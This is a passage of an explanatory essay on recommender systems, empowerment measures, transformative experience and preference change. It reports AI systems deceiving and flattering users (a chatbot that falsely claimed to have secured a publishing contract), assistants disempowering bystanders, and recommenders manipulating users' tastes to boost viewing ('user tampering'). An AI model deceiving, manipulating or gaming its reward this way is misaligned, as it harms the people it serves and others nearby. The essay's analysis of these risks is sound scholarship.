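Sgarro and Ramachandran call the endless feed an "unfreedom" because personalisation narrows what people see to what they have chosen before, and because people can't easily move to another platform when all their friends are on this one. The argument about narrowing is less persuasive than the one about moving, since they offer no measurements and recommenders can also introduce people to things they would never have found. They recommend the capability approach mainly for social media and other public spaces online. They argue that consumers in a market economy don't usually decide what a company sells, but citizens have a right to say how they interact with one another.

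Recommenders for jobs and education affect people's opportunities more directly. *From Engagement to Empowerment* (Vineis and Tolomei, 2026) criticizes researchers for working on fairness, diversity and transparency separately, often repairing only one stage of a recommender. It proposes the capability approach as a common framework and maps a recommender's components onto the approach's concepts. The mapping reveals what the paper calls structural and recursive gaps, which limit users' real opportunities.

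Such a gap might sustain itself on a job site. Suppose the site never shows a warehouse worker any apprenticeships because people with similar histories rarely clicked on them. The worker can't apply for a post they haven't seen, and the site's model treats the missing application as a lack of interest. Making the final ranking fairer would not help, because the site drops the apprenticeships earlier, when it chooses which vacancies to score. Even if they did appear, the worker might have no way of getting to the workplace by seven in the morning, which an engineer who looked only at the ranking would also miss.

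Someone has to decide which capabilities count. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, while Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public discussion. Sgarro and Ramachandran follow Sen, and Vineis and Tolomei want users to take part in the design. Participation makes the choice more legitimate, but Stray and colleagues warn that it can't relieve designers of responsibility, since someone still has to decide what participants vote on. Participants may also misstate their preferences to get the result they want. A company that drew up its own list would be tempted to choose whatever its product already does well, for example by counting "connection" as a capability and measuring it by friend requests.

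### Control measured in bits

Computer scientists have a definition of empowerment that needs neither a list of capabilities nor any knowledge of what the person wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. Information-theoretic empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine its later situation:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

S is the present situation, A is an action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the situation afterwards. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify which one occurred. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is taken over all the probabilities a person could assign to their actions, so the score depends on what they could bring about rather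 than what they usually do.

Suppose an app has four buttons, and that it has four feeds to offer.

| What the buttons do | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Each leads to its own feed | 2 bits |
| Two lead to one feed and two to another | 1 bit |
| Each leads to its own feed 70% of the time, and to each of the others 10% of the time | 0.64 bits |
| All lead to the same feed | 0 bits |
| Each leads to one of the four feeds at random | 0 bits |

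In the first case, the result is uncertain until someone presses a button and certain afterwards, so all 2 bits come from the action. When all the buttons lead to the same feed, there is no uncertainty to remove. A feed that changes at random offers variety that the user doesn't control. Unreliable controls also lower the score sharply. Buttons that work 70% of the time provide less than a third of the control that perfect ones do.

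The maximum is difficult to calculate in realistic settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later. Oddly, a person who presses the recipe button every time scores 0 bits on this measure, even if the button works perfectly, because their action is completely predictable.

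### Assistants trained to empower

Engineers can train an assistant to raise this score for the person it is helping, in the hope that more control will help them reach their goal, whatever it is. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, first tried this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person trying to reach a particular square. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted.

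They compared it with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. When the person started in the centre of the grid, the empowering assistant succeeded in all 100 trials. An assistant that considered every square a possible goal succeeded in 50%, and one that chose between two wrong candidates succeeded in 55%. These assistants failed when they put a block on top of the real goal, because the person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. A music service that has wrongly ruled out folk music for a listener is in a similar position. But goal inference worked better than empowerment when the assistant had a short list that included the right square. It also succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowering assistant.

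Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but did not have the site's location. For speed, the copilot's training used a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of positions the craft could reach from its current one. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the empowering one, which had learned to steady the craft. They also rated the empowering copilot higher for leaving them in control, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

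The result depended on how much weight the researchers gave to empowerment. When they gave it too much, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a craft on the ground can't move anywhere else. A recommender could fail in a similar way if it keeps offering alternatives to someone who has already found what they came for.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Programmers often find that an assistant begins well, then writes too much and builds the wrong thing. Ellis and colleagues took existing programs and used a language model to find how much of the upcoming code was predictable at each point. They trained the assistant to suggest the predictable code and then stop, so that the programmer would make the next real decision.

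In an experiment, 18 programmers worked with this assistant and with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. 78% of the programmers said they would rather use the empowering assistant. On average, the group accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. In separate tests with a language model playing the programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant.

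These results are encouraging for coding, but the experiment was small, and all the tasks were competition-style problems. The assistant's suggestions were also about half as long as the other assistant's, so people may have preferred them just for being shorter. In the simulated tests, however, assistants restricted to even shorter suggestions did worse, which is evidence that where a suggestion ends matters too.

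The method would need changing before it could improve a feed. Writing a programmer's predictable next line usually helps, because the programmer is glad not to type it. But a viewer's predictable next action may be to watch another car crash, and an assistant that carried it out would be doing the same thing as autoplay. The designer would need another way to tell routine from impulse, which would mean relying again on second-order desires, which the mathematics was meant to make unnecessary.

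Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use the same measure as a sign of how capable AI agents are. They calculate the empowerment of the agent itself, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent's users have gained any control.

### Options that nobody needs

Adding an option can never lower an information-theoretic score. A menu of 1,024 feeds scores 10 bits if every choice works, five times as much as a menu of four, though few people would want to read it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that the measure doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning, whether people attain their goals, or how to combine the power of several people.

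The formula also gives trivial options the same value as important ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer a useless interface to a helpful one. Their example can be adapted to an app. Suppose a user has one of four goals and can take three actions. In one version of the app, the user can change seven settings for colours and fonts but cannot reach any goal. At each step the user can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the other version, the switches don't work, but the user can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. The assistant would choose the version with working switches, and adding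 more switches would widen the gap.

Heitzig and Potham propose measuring power by attainment instead. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability C that the person would reach it if they tried, and then combine the estimates:

Power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable opportunities over doubtful ones. If ζ is 2, two goals a person is certain to reach give a power of 1, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0. The useless switches add nothing. This measure is close to a mathematical form of Sen's idea of capability, and it has the same weakness, because someone must supply the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham try to avoid the problem by including any condition a person might desire, but in practice a designer has to use a finite list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system which maximises this score can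 manipulate the choice of goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a way to monitor a working system from its records. It requires two statistics. The first, P, is the share of visits in which people get what they came for. The second, K, is the average number of goals on the list that a visit satisfies, whether the person had them or not. With N goals on the list, K/N is the rate at which people would succeed by chance. From these one can calculate a minimum for how much the course of a visit depends on the user's goal:

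D = P log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − q)), where q = K/N

Suppose each visitor to a cooking site has one of eight possible goals. Visitors achieve their goal 75% of the time, and an average visit satisfies two of the eight, so a goal picked at random would be satisfied 25% of the time. D is then about 0.79 bits. If visitors succeeded only 25% of the time, D would be 0, because their goals would have made no difference to what happened.

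D should be read together with the success rate, because it is also positive, at about 0.42 bits, when visitors never get what they came for but satisfy two other goals each time. A site that always served desserts to people looking for soup would be responding to their goals, but in the wrong way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the calculation for monitoring, not training, since a system rewarded for its own score would learn to corrupt it.

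### Other people's options

Helping one person can take control away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet. To test how common this might be, they added a bystander to a grid with movable boxes and generated 400 random layouts. They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment when the assistant was trained and when it moved at random.

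Assistants trained to empower the user disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from assistants that could briefly freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to serve. Other assistants harmed a bystander by failing to help, leaving it trapped in a corner because the user had no reason to go there.

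Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 layouts where an empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also made the user significantly less successful, and nobody knows how much weight each person's empowerment should get. The percentages come from small grids and don't apply to real platforms, but the same conflict arises wherever people compete for something scarce. If a job site puts one applicant at the top of an employer's search results, another applicant has to appear lower down.

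### What a designer would measure

The accounts can conflict over a single feature. Suppose the woman who opens a video app to look for recipes sets a lock that closes the app after five videos, and she can't undo the lock until morning.

| Account | What the designer would measure | Effect of the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Videos she planned to watch and videos she watched; whether she still endorses the lock a month later; whether she can correctly explain why she saw a video | Good, if she still endorses it |
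| Capability | Whether she, and people with less time or money, can really cook something new | Depends on what else she can do with the evening |
| Information-theoretic empowerment | How many different situations her actions can reliably produce | Bad after the fifth video, when every button leads to a closed app |
| Attainment of goals | How often visitors find what they came for, compared with chance | Good, if the recipe appears among the first five |

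Whether the lock empowers her by the information-theoretic measure also depends on how far ahead the designer looks. The lock removes options over the next ten minutes, but it may add some over a month if she spends the evenings learning to cook.

The measurements also differ in how much work they take. A company could estimate the reliability of its controls without asking anyone, by running test accounts that press "not interested" and recording whether their feeds change. Bits are therefore a useful check on whether a control does anything, though a poor goal for the whole system. To measure authenticity, the company would have to ask people about their plans beforehand and their regrets afterwards. To measure capability, it would also have to study people who gave up or never joined, because they leave few or no records.

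Attainment is probably the best of the four measures for a service that people use with a purpose, since colour switches can't inflate it and it doesn't reward long visits. But to measure it, the company has to know what each visitor came for, and many people open a feed with no goal. Ellie House wasn't looking for anything about her sexuality when Netflix made its suggestions, so a count of goals attained would have missed the most important thing its recommendations did for her.

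## What it means to transform a user, and when that is acceptable

A service that helps someone reach a fixed goal is fairly easy to judge. A cook who wanted a soup recipe can say whether she got one, and her standard is the same before and after. When a service changes what a person values, as with the hip-hop fan who came to love jazz, the standard changes too. If the fan now approves of the result, that approval rests on values the recommendations produced.

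Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through life choices such as having a child, changing religion or taking up a career.

### Dracula's offer

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, introduces the idea of transformative experience with a thought experiment in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), a summary of Paul's 2014 book. Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. The person has toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, who all recommend it. A friend who accepted says that the idea of drinking blood disgusted him at first and that he is now very happy, but that only a vampire can understand what is good about being one. The person knows as much as any human can and still doesn't know what being a vampire would be like. They also can't rule out that the bite has warped the judgment of everyone who recommends it.

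Paul separates two kinds of change. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and they could not have learned this any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian, a foul-smelling fruit. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or their sense of who they are, which tasting durian rarely does. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in both ways, as having a first child, Paul's main real-life example, usually is.

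They cause trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to pick the option with the highest expected value:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Each p is the probability of an outcome, and each v is its value to the person choosing. Someone without children can look up the odds of sleepless nights, but on Paul's view they can't assign a v to life as a parent, because much of its value depends on what that life is like. Becoming a parent may also change the v of everything else. For example, a person who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home.

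Paul's solution is that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience because they want to discover who they will become. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Agnes Callard objects that this gives no reason to prefer one discovery to another. Paul's solution would also be far too permissive as a rule for recommenders, since someone who joins a cult also discovers who they will become.

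### Opting, converting, drifting and aspiring

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier raised a similar problem in *Big Decisions* (2006), which compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, a theory that works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. An example of a small decision, from Oxford University Press (2021), is which of several identical boxes of corn flakes to take from a shelf. Deliberating would be silly, so people just pick one. Big decisions are irreversible and change the person who makes them.

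Ullmann-Margalit describes three ways people enter a new life. A person who opts makes the choice knowingly and afterwards remains aware of the life they turned down. A person who converts finds that a new outlook has taken hold of them, as Saul did on the road to Damascus. A person who drifts takes a series of small steps without noticing that they add up to a commitment, like a graduate who accepts a temporary job at a bank and is still there 20 years later. These terms describe how someone entered a life, not how well it turned out, so the banker may be perfectly content.

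Recommenders mostly change their users gradually. A music app can turn a hip-hop fan into a jazz lover one track at a time, without ever offering the listener that choice. Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences are gradual, so a change can be important even without a dramatic moment.

Callard's idea of aspiration explains how gradual change can still be a person's own work. An aspirant works towards a value that they don't yet fully grasp. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music. They don't love it yet, or they wouldn't need to learn, but they see enough in it to tell that they are missing something. This gives them what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that they will understand properly only once they have changed.

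In *Liberal education and the possibility of valuational progress*, Callard contrasts aspirants with self-cultivators, who acquire skills or habits that serve values they already have. A sales manager who learns Portuguese to win contracts in Brazil is a self-cultivator. Her colleague is an aspirant who has read one Portuguese poem in translation and suspects there is more to it.

This distinction matters for ranking because an aspirant's early behaviour looks like dislike. Suppose a listener decides to get into opera, skips most of the first ten arias and goes back to familiar songs for a rest. A system that predicts enjoyment from skips will soon stop offering opera. To help, the service has to know that the listener is trying to become someone who enjoys opera, and it probably has to start with short, accessible pieces and explain what to listen for.

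Wolfson objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Many people do take up opera for the ordinary reason that an aria moved them. But Callard's account still fits the dull weeks after the first excitement has worn off, when the listener can't yet follow the music.

### What AI can't predict about a changed life

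Someone deciding whether to have a child might hope that an AI system could supply the missing value. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that it can't, even if the system is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from all the data there is. The argument can be set out like this:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough idea of how much value each option would bring them.
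2. Nobody can work this out alone for a transformative option, because the value depends on an experience they have not had.
3. An AI system can predict the value from other people's reports, which express other people's values, or from the person's own records, which contain nothing about living through this experience.
4. Even an accurate prediction leaves open how much weight the person should give to their present values and how much to their future ones. That is a question about what they ought to do, and more data won't answer it.
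5. Therefore AI can't make a transformative choice rational for someone who could not have made it rationally without AI.

Villiger uses the "personalised patient preference predictor" to test the claim about data. This proposed system would use an unconscious patient's emails and posts to infer which treatment they would want. Applied to parenthood, such a system might count how many baby videos a person watches. But it can't use the count to predict whether they would enjoy parenthood without a generalisation, such as "people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more", which comes from data about other people. The system could instead find a pattern in the person's own life, perhaps that they usually enjoy whatever they have written about warmly. However, there is little reason to expect the pattern to hold for an experience unlike any they have had.

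Other people's reports of how much they valued an experience are also hard to convert to one's own scale. Decision theorists measure value on a scale like temperature, where the zero and the size of a unit are arbitrary. A report that parenthood was worth 40 is as uninformative as a temperature of 40 that might be Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can convert between temperature scales because they share two fixed points, the freezing and boiling of water, but Villiger doubts that people's values have any. Satisfaction ratings from 1 to 7 are easier to collect, but two people may not mean the same thing by "liked".

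Villiger also considers a digital twin, a language model trained on someone's messages and then altered to imitate that person as a parent. Talking to it might make their future self feel more familiar. But the twin has never raised a child, and Villiger sees no reason why it would help more than a real parent who used to be much like the person.

Villiger sees a larger role for AI when someone can assess two options and neither is better, but they are too different to choose between by coin toss. A student choosing between medicine and philosophy, for example, may be weighing care for others against the pursuit of truth. Talking with an AI system can help the student find a reason to commit to one, and the reason is the student's own if they recognise and adopt it. A recommender that learns only from behaviour can't distinguish such a commitment from a preference the student already had.

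### Asking people who have been through it

Villiger may underrate reports from similar people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who think that people can learn a good deal about parenthood without becoming parents. Elizabeth Harman points to people who have cared for a much younger sibling or watched a close friend become a parent. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parents lose sleep and money, and that graduate students already know what it is like to lose both. Paul replies that if someone really has learned enough in this way, parenthood won't be transformative for them. Her definition then still holds, but fewer people face the problem.

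A thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa separates knowing an experience's value from knowing what it is like. Everyone who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but nobody can describe it, and it still seems rational to look. Paul answers that a person who decides this way relies on values that others have assigned, so the choice isn't authentically theirs. This is a fair worry about letting statistics run one's life, but it doesn't show that the statistics are uninformative. Villiger also accepts that ordinary rational choices involve approximation and some mistaken beliefs, so it is hard to see why a careful estimate from similar people could never be good enough. When similar people's reports agree with the person's own records, Villiger's dilemma is much weaker.

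The estimate has to come from people who are similar in the relevant ways. Sarah Moss gives the example of a survey in which 50% of people who have given birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or hasn't decided, can't conclude from the survey that her chance is 50%. With transformative experiences, people often can't tell which of their traits make them exceptions.

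People who gave up also tend to be missing from the data. Suppose a job site suggests nursing to office workers, and 1,000 of them retrain. Three years later, 600 are still nurses, and 90% of those are glad they switched. Of the 400 who left, 20% are glad. Surveying only the working nurses would give a figure of 90%, but the figure for all 1,000 is 62%. The site would also need to survey similar people who stayed in office work, because they may be just as happy.

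Good testimony can therefore narrow Paul's gap by giving a person a rough idea of how people like them have fared, though not of what the life will be like from the inside. It does not solve Dracula's problem, because everyone who testifies has already changed.

### The illusion of opting

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) asks whether people who take advice from AI are really choosing at all. Ji begins with a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to meet an agent in his town, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

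Ji calls this an extreme case of a common problem, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A person truly opts only if they can understand which futures a choice opens and closes, question how others have framed it, and revise it.
2. People develop this ability through schools, role models, recognition and chances to experiment, and some get far fewer of these than others. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai calls it the "capacity to aspire".
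3. AI systems that rank paths and give confident advice can make one future look settled and desirable, and hide others, before the person has tested any of them.
4. People can therefore seem to be choosing when they are really converting or drifting. Those with the least support can least afford the mistake.
5. So it is not enough for AI advice on major decisions to be accurate, fair and explainable. It must also protect and develop people's ability to choose.

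Ji draws three requirements from this. Suppose a 19-year-old asks an AI careers adviser whether to study computer science. Existential honesty requires the adviser to admit what it can't know. It may give employment figures, but it should add that they don't show what becoming a programmer would mean to her, that it has treated a high salary as success, and that it has left out some careers. Ecological rationality requires advice that fits her circumstances. A student with two engineers in the family will treat the answer as one opinion among several, but a student who knows no graduates may have no other guidance. Counterfactual reparation requires companies and institutions to help people recover alternatives they gave up because of bad advice. They might keep a record of the assumptions behind the recommendation, let her revisit the decision, and help her return to a course she turned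 down.

Existential honesty is the easiest of these to carry out, and it follows from the limits that Villiger describes. Reparation is much harder, because someone would have to show that she would have become a nurse if the adviser had answered differently.

The claim that AI weakens people's ability to choose needs more evidence than Ji provides. The guard was told a plain falsehood, which people can condemn without a new concept. Ji's more ordinary case is a student who picks computer science because AI has made it look valuable, then finds that AI has changed the market for junior programmers. But that market would have changed regardless of what a recommender showed the student. Parents and teachers also present careers as settled facts. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable and says AI is especially dangerous because it compresses a slow, revisable process into a quick,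 closed one. Researchers could test this by counting how many paths people seriously consider with and without an AI adviser. That number might well rise for a teenager whose school has one careers counsellor for 600 pupils.

Ji also treats conversion as something people are coerced into. Ullmann-Margalit's notes take a broader view, quoting William James on conversions brought about by love, ambition or patriotic devotion. This allows for a conversion that nobody forced and that the person has no cause to regret.

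### Consent before and approval after

The simplest rule for a service that might change its users is to ask them first. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should tell that person and get their agreement before showing the recommendation. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content.

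Consent works poorly for the changes Paul describes, because people can't yet understand what they would be agreeing to. Requiring consent would also block many good changes. The hip-hop fan, for example, would have refused jazz if asked. A weaker kind of consent is more practical. People can agree to a process without knowing the result, for example by asking for music outside their usual taste.

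The opposite rule is to ask people afterwards whether they approve of the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed this rule for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any choices. They consider a nudge legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, the government nudges a man who prefers to stay child-free into adopting a child. He bonds with the child and is now delighted that he was nudged. The nudge passes the test only because it led him to approve of it, and the same test would permit any other change that makes people approve of it afterwards.

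A user's later approval may also not favour one option over another. Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that people might be happy with whatever they chose in a life-changing decision. If the hip-hop fan would have been equally glad to end up loving jazz, flamenco or drum and bass, the service can't use later approval to choose which to recommend.

Requiring approval both before and after blocks the nudge above, but it does not block a second case from Pettigrew. The numbers show how much each man values the two lives.

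| | Life as a parent | Child-free life |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 8 | 12 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 128 | 4 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 128 | 120 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 12 | 8 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so he approves of the choice at both times. But adopting has taken him from a life he valued at 120 to one he values at 12.

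Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values of a person's present and future selves. If the present self has a weight of three quarters, parenthood scores 38 for the happy parent, and staying child-free, which leaves his values unchanged, scores 12. For the unhappy parent, parenthood scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. Pettigrew accepts a nudge if weighted scores like these favour it both before and after. This test rejects nudging the unhappy parent towards parenthood, but it accepts the nudge on the happy parent, which had seemed illegitimate.

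That result is awkward for anyone who wants to restrain persuasive technology. The happy parent's future self is so enthusiastic that giving it a weight of only about 3% makes parenthood the better choice. A feed that turned people into fanatics could be justified in the same way. As a safeguard, Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. But a company would have to know what weights its users assign to their future selves, and Pettigrew admits that these are hard to discover and that many people have never set them. The averages also assume that 128 means the same before and after adoption, which brings back the problem of scales without fixed points.

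### Learning to want less

Both kinds of approval are unreliable when people have adjusted their wishes to a lack of options. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. In Aesop's fable, for example, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Suppose a cleaner left school at 15, knows nobody who went back to study, and says she has no interest in courses. A site that respects her stated wishes will never show her one. If it keeps offering only cleaning jobs and she stays content, she will also approve of its recommendations afterwards. Ji's argument about unequal chances to aspire suggests that both her stated wishes and her later approval partly reflect what has been available to her, because she has had little opportunity to try out other futures.

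It would be arrogant, though, to dismiss her contentment. Outsiders often assume that disabled people who say their lives are good have lowered their standards, but disability advocates cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that deafness, for example, is a difference and not a misfortune. The cleaner may have considered studying and decided that she prefers free evenings. A site could find out by letting her try studying, perhaps through a free two-week course with paid time off, and then asking her again. If she still prefers her job, there is much less reason to doubt her. Showing her the course once also intrudes on her much less than pushing her towards it until she gives in.

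### Openness and a way back

Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that covert influence undermines autonomy because it leaves people with preferences they can't correctly explain. For example, a listener might believe she found jazz by following her curiosity, when the company recommended it to save on royalties.

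Taken strictly, this would rule out too much, because hardly anyone can trace where all their tastes came from. Villiger mentions the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which affects people who hear the radio in a shop. A milder version would ask whether people still want the preference after learning how they got it. The listener might not mind the royalties and might keep the records. But openness alone doesn't make influence acceptable. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even if they know about it and understand how it works. A casino could publish the psychology behind its slot machines and still profit from gamblers who can't stop.

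A recommender can also protect users by making its changes reversible. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people facing a big decision can take it in small steps that leave a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. A music service could similarly introduce jazz as a separate playlist that listeners could delete if they didn't like it.

But people also drift through small steps. Each one is easy to reverse, and nobody notices when the whole series has become impossible to reverse. Paul adds that people can sometimes undo an action without undoing its effect on them. The lasting effect of X's algorithm on users' political attitudes is some evidence of this. Being able to reverse a change is also of little use to someone who no longer wants to. But a permanent change can be entirely welcome, such as learning to read, which few people would want to undo.

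### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think rules like these overlook the changes in taste that people want. A system that prevented every change would prevent those too, so a recommender needs to know its users' meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Some concern present tastes, like the smoker's wish not to want the cigarette. Others concern future tastes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to learn to like mushrooms by cooking them, but object to being persuaded by hidden advertising.

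A service can ask its users about this. Ashton and Franklin suggest that it could show a user what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them say whether it is right. The user might explain that they watched four musicals with a visiting aunt.

This is probably the most useful criterion for a recommender, because it separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones without anyone having to predict what a new life will be like. It would have kept opera in the aspiring listener's queue. It also has limits, which Ashton and Franklin partly acknowledge. A system could change the meta-preference first and then satisfy it, and they say nobody knows how easy that would be. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a mild wish to enjoy documentaries doesn't justify hiding someone's favourite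 comedies.

People also have no meta-preferences about things they have never imagined, and a big enough change will alter the ones they have. Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring after they did, and he didn't want to end up with their tastes. Eventually he had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. His old self had disapproved of the new preferences and his new self approved of them, so appealing to his meta-preferences doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two selves.

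### A language app, a music service and a feed

The criteria lead to different verdicts on three services that can all change people. One is a hypothetical feed that radicalises a user who joined it for local news. Franklin and colleagues cite research which found that systems built to maintain engagement will recommend extremist content, though this finding alone doesn't show how many viewers adopt those views.

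| Criterion | Language-learning app | Music service that introduces jazz | Radicalising feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Yes, to learning the language | Only if the listener asked for unfamiliar music | No |
| Approval afterwards | Likely among those who persist | Likely, and partly a product of repeated listening | Likely, and often fervent |
| Openness | High, since the lessons are visible | Depends on whether the company explains its choices | Low |
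| A way back | Learners can stop whenever they like | Listeners can return to their old music | Users can delete the app, but may have lost their friends |
| Meta-preferences | The learner wants to become a speaker | Unknown until the service asks | Opposed at first, then altered |

The language app does best and comes closest to Callard's aspiration, because most of the effort is the learner's own. It can still go wrong, since many such apps display a streak, the number of days in a row a person has practised. A learner who opens the app at 11:58 every night and repeats the easiest lesson to save a 400-day streak has drifted from learning Portuguese to keeping the streak. She consented to the app teaching her the language, but not to this change in her aims.

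The music service could become nearly as acceptable by asking listeners whether they would like to hear music outside their usual taste. It should also disclose any commercial reason for favouring jazz. A small amount of unrequested novelty seems harmless even without an answer, because the stakes are low and listeners can easily go back.

The feed fails every test except later approval, so later approval should never be the only test. The case against the feed is less clear under Callard's idea of aspiration, because recruits to extreme movements often study hard for a cause they only half understand at first, so they too may be aspiring.

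The criteria also do little to test whether the new values are good. Suppose a second user came for local news and the same methods turned her into a campaigner against a real injustice, such as a factory poisoning a river. Her row of answers could be identical to the extremist's. Many people would be glad of her conversion and horrified by his, and they would have to explain why by discussing the two causes and the people each affects.

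## Rules for a system that changes what its users want

Users' wishes about how their tastes should change protect them only if the recommender system can act on those wishes. Several groups of computer scientists have tried to write rules for this that a program can compute. They worry mainly about systems that plan ahead, because such a system may do better by changing a user's tastes than by satisfying them.

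Suppose a video service can show a man either documentaries or outrage clips, and it sticks with whichever it picks. He watches 30 minutes of documentaries a day, or 10 minutes of clips before he loses patience. After four weeks of clips, his taste shifts, and from then on he watches 60 minutes of them a day. The service's software adds up his daily minutes over the weeks it plans for.

| Weeks planned for | Total for documentaries | Total for outrage clips |
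|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 180 | 160 |
| 7 | 210 | 220 |
| 52 | 1,560 | 2,920 |

The totals are weeks multiplied by daily minutes, so a year of clips scores (4 × 10) + (48 × 60) = 2,920. Software that plans one week ahead shows the man documentaries, and software that plans seven or more weeks ahead shows him clips. Compared with showing documentaries, the service loses 20 minutes of viewing a day for the first four weeks of clips and gains 30 minutes a day afterwards. If the company rewards the software for total viewing, nobody has to ask for the switch to clips.

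Engineers often make software count later rewards for less, giving each week's minutes γ times the weight of the previous week's, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the software plans indefinitely far ahead, clips score higher when 10(1 − γ⁴) + 60γ⁴ is more than 30, or when γ is above about 0.8. A 25% weekly discount would therefore protect the viewer, but a 15% discount would not.

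Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions, so it can discover investments like this one. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the result "user tampering", and note that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning. Under their definition, software is exploiting its influence if it would recommend different things from software trained the same way in a world where recommendations can't affect tastes. Software that plans a year ahead is therefore tampering when it shows our viewer clips, because it would show him documentaries in a world where he would never watch more than 10 minutes of clips a day.

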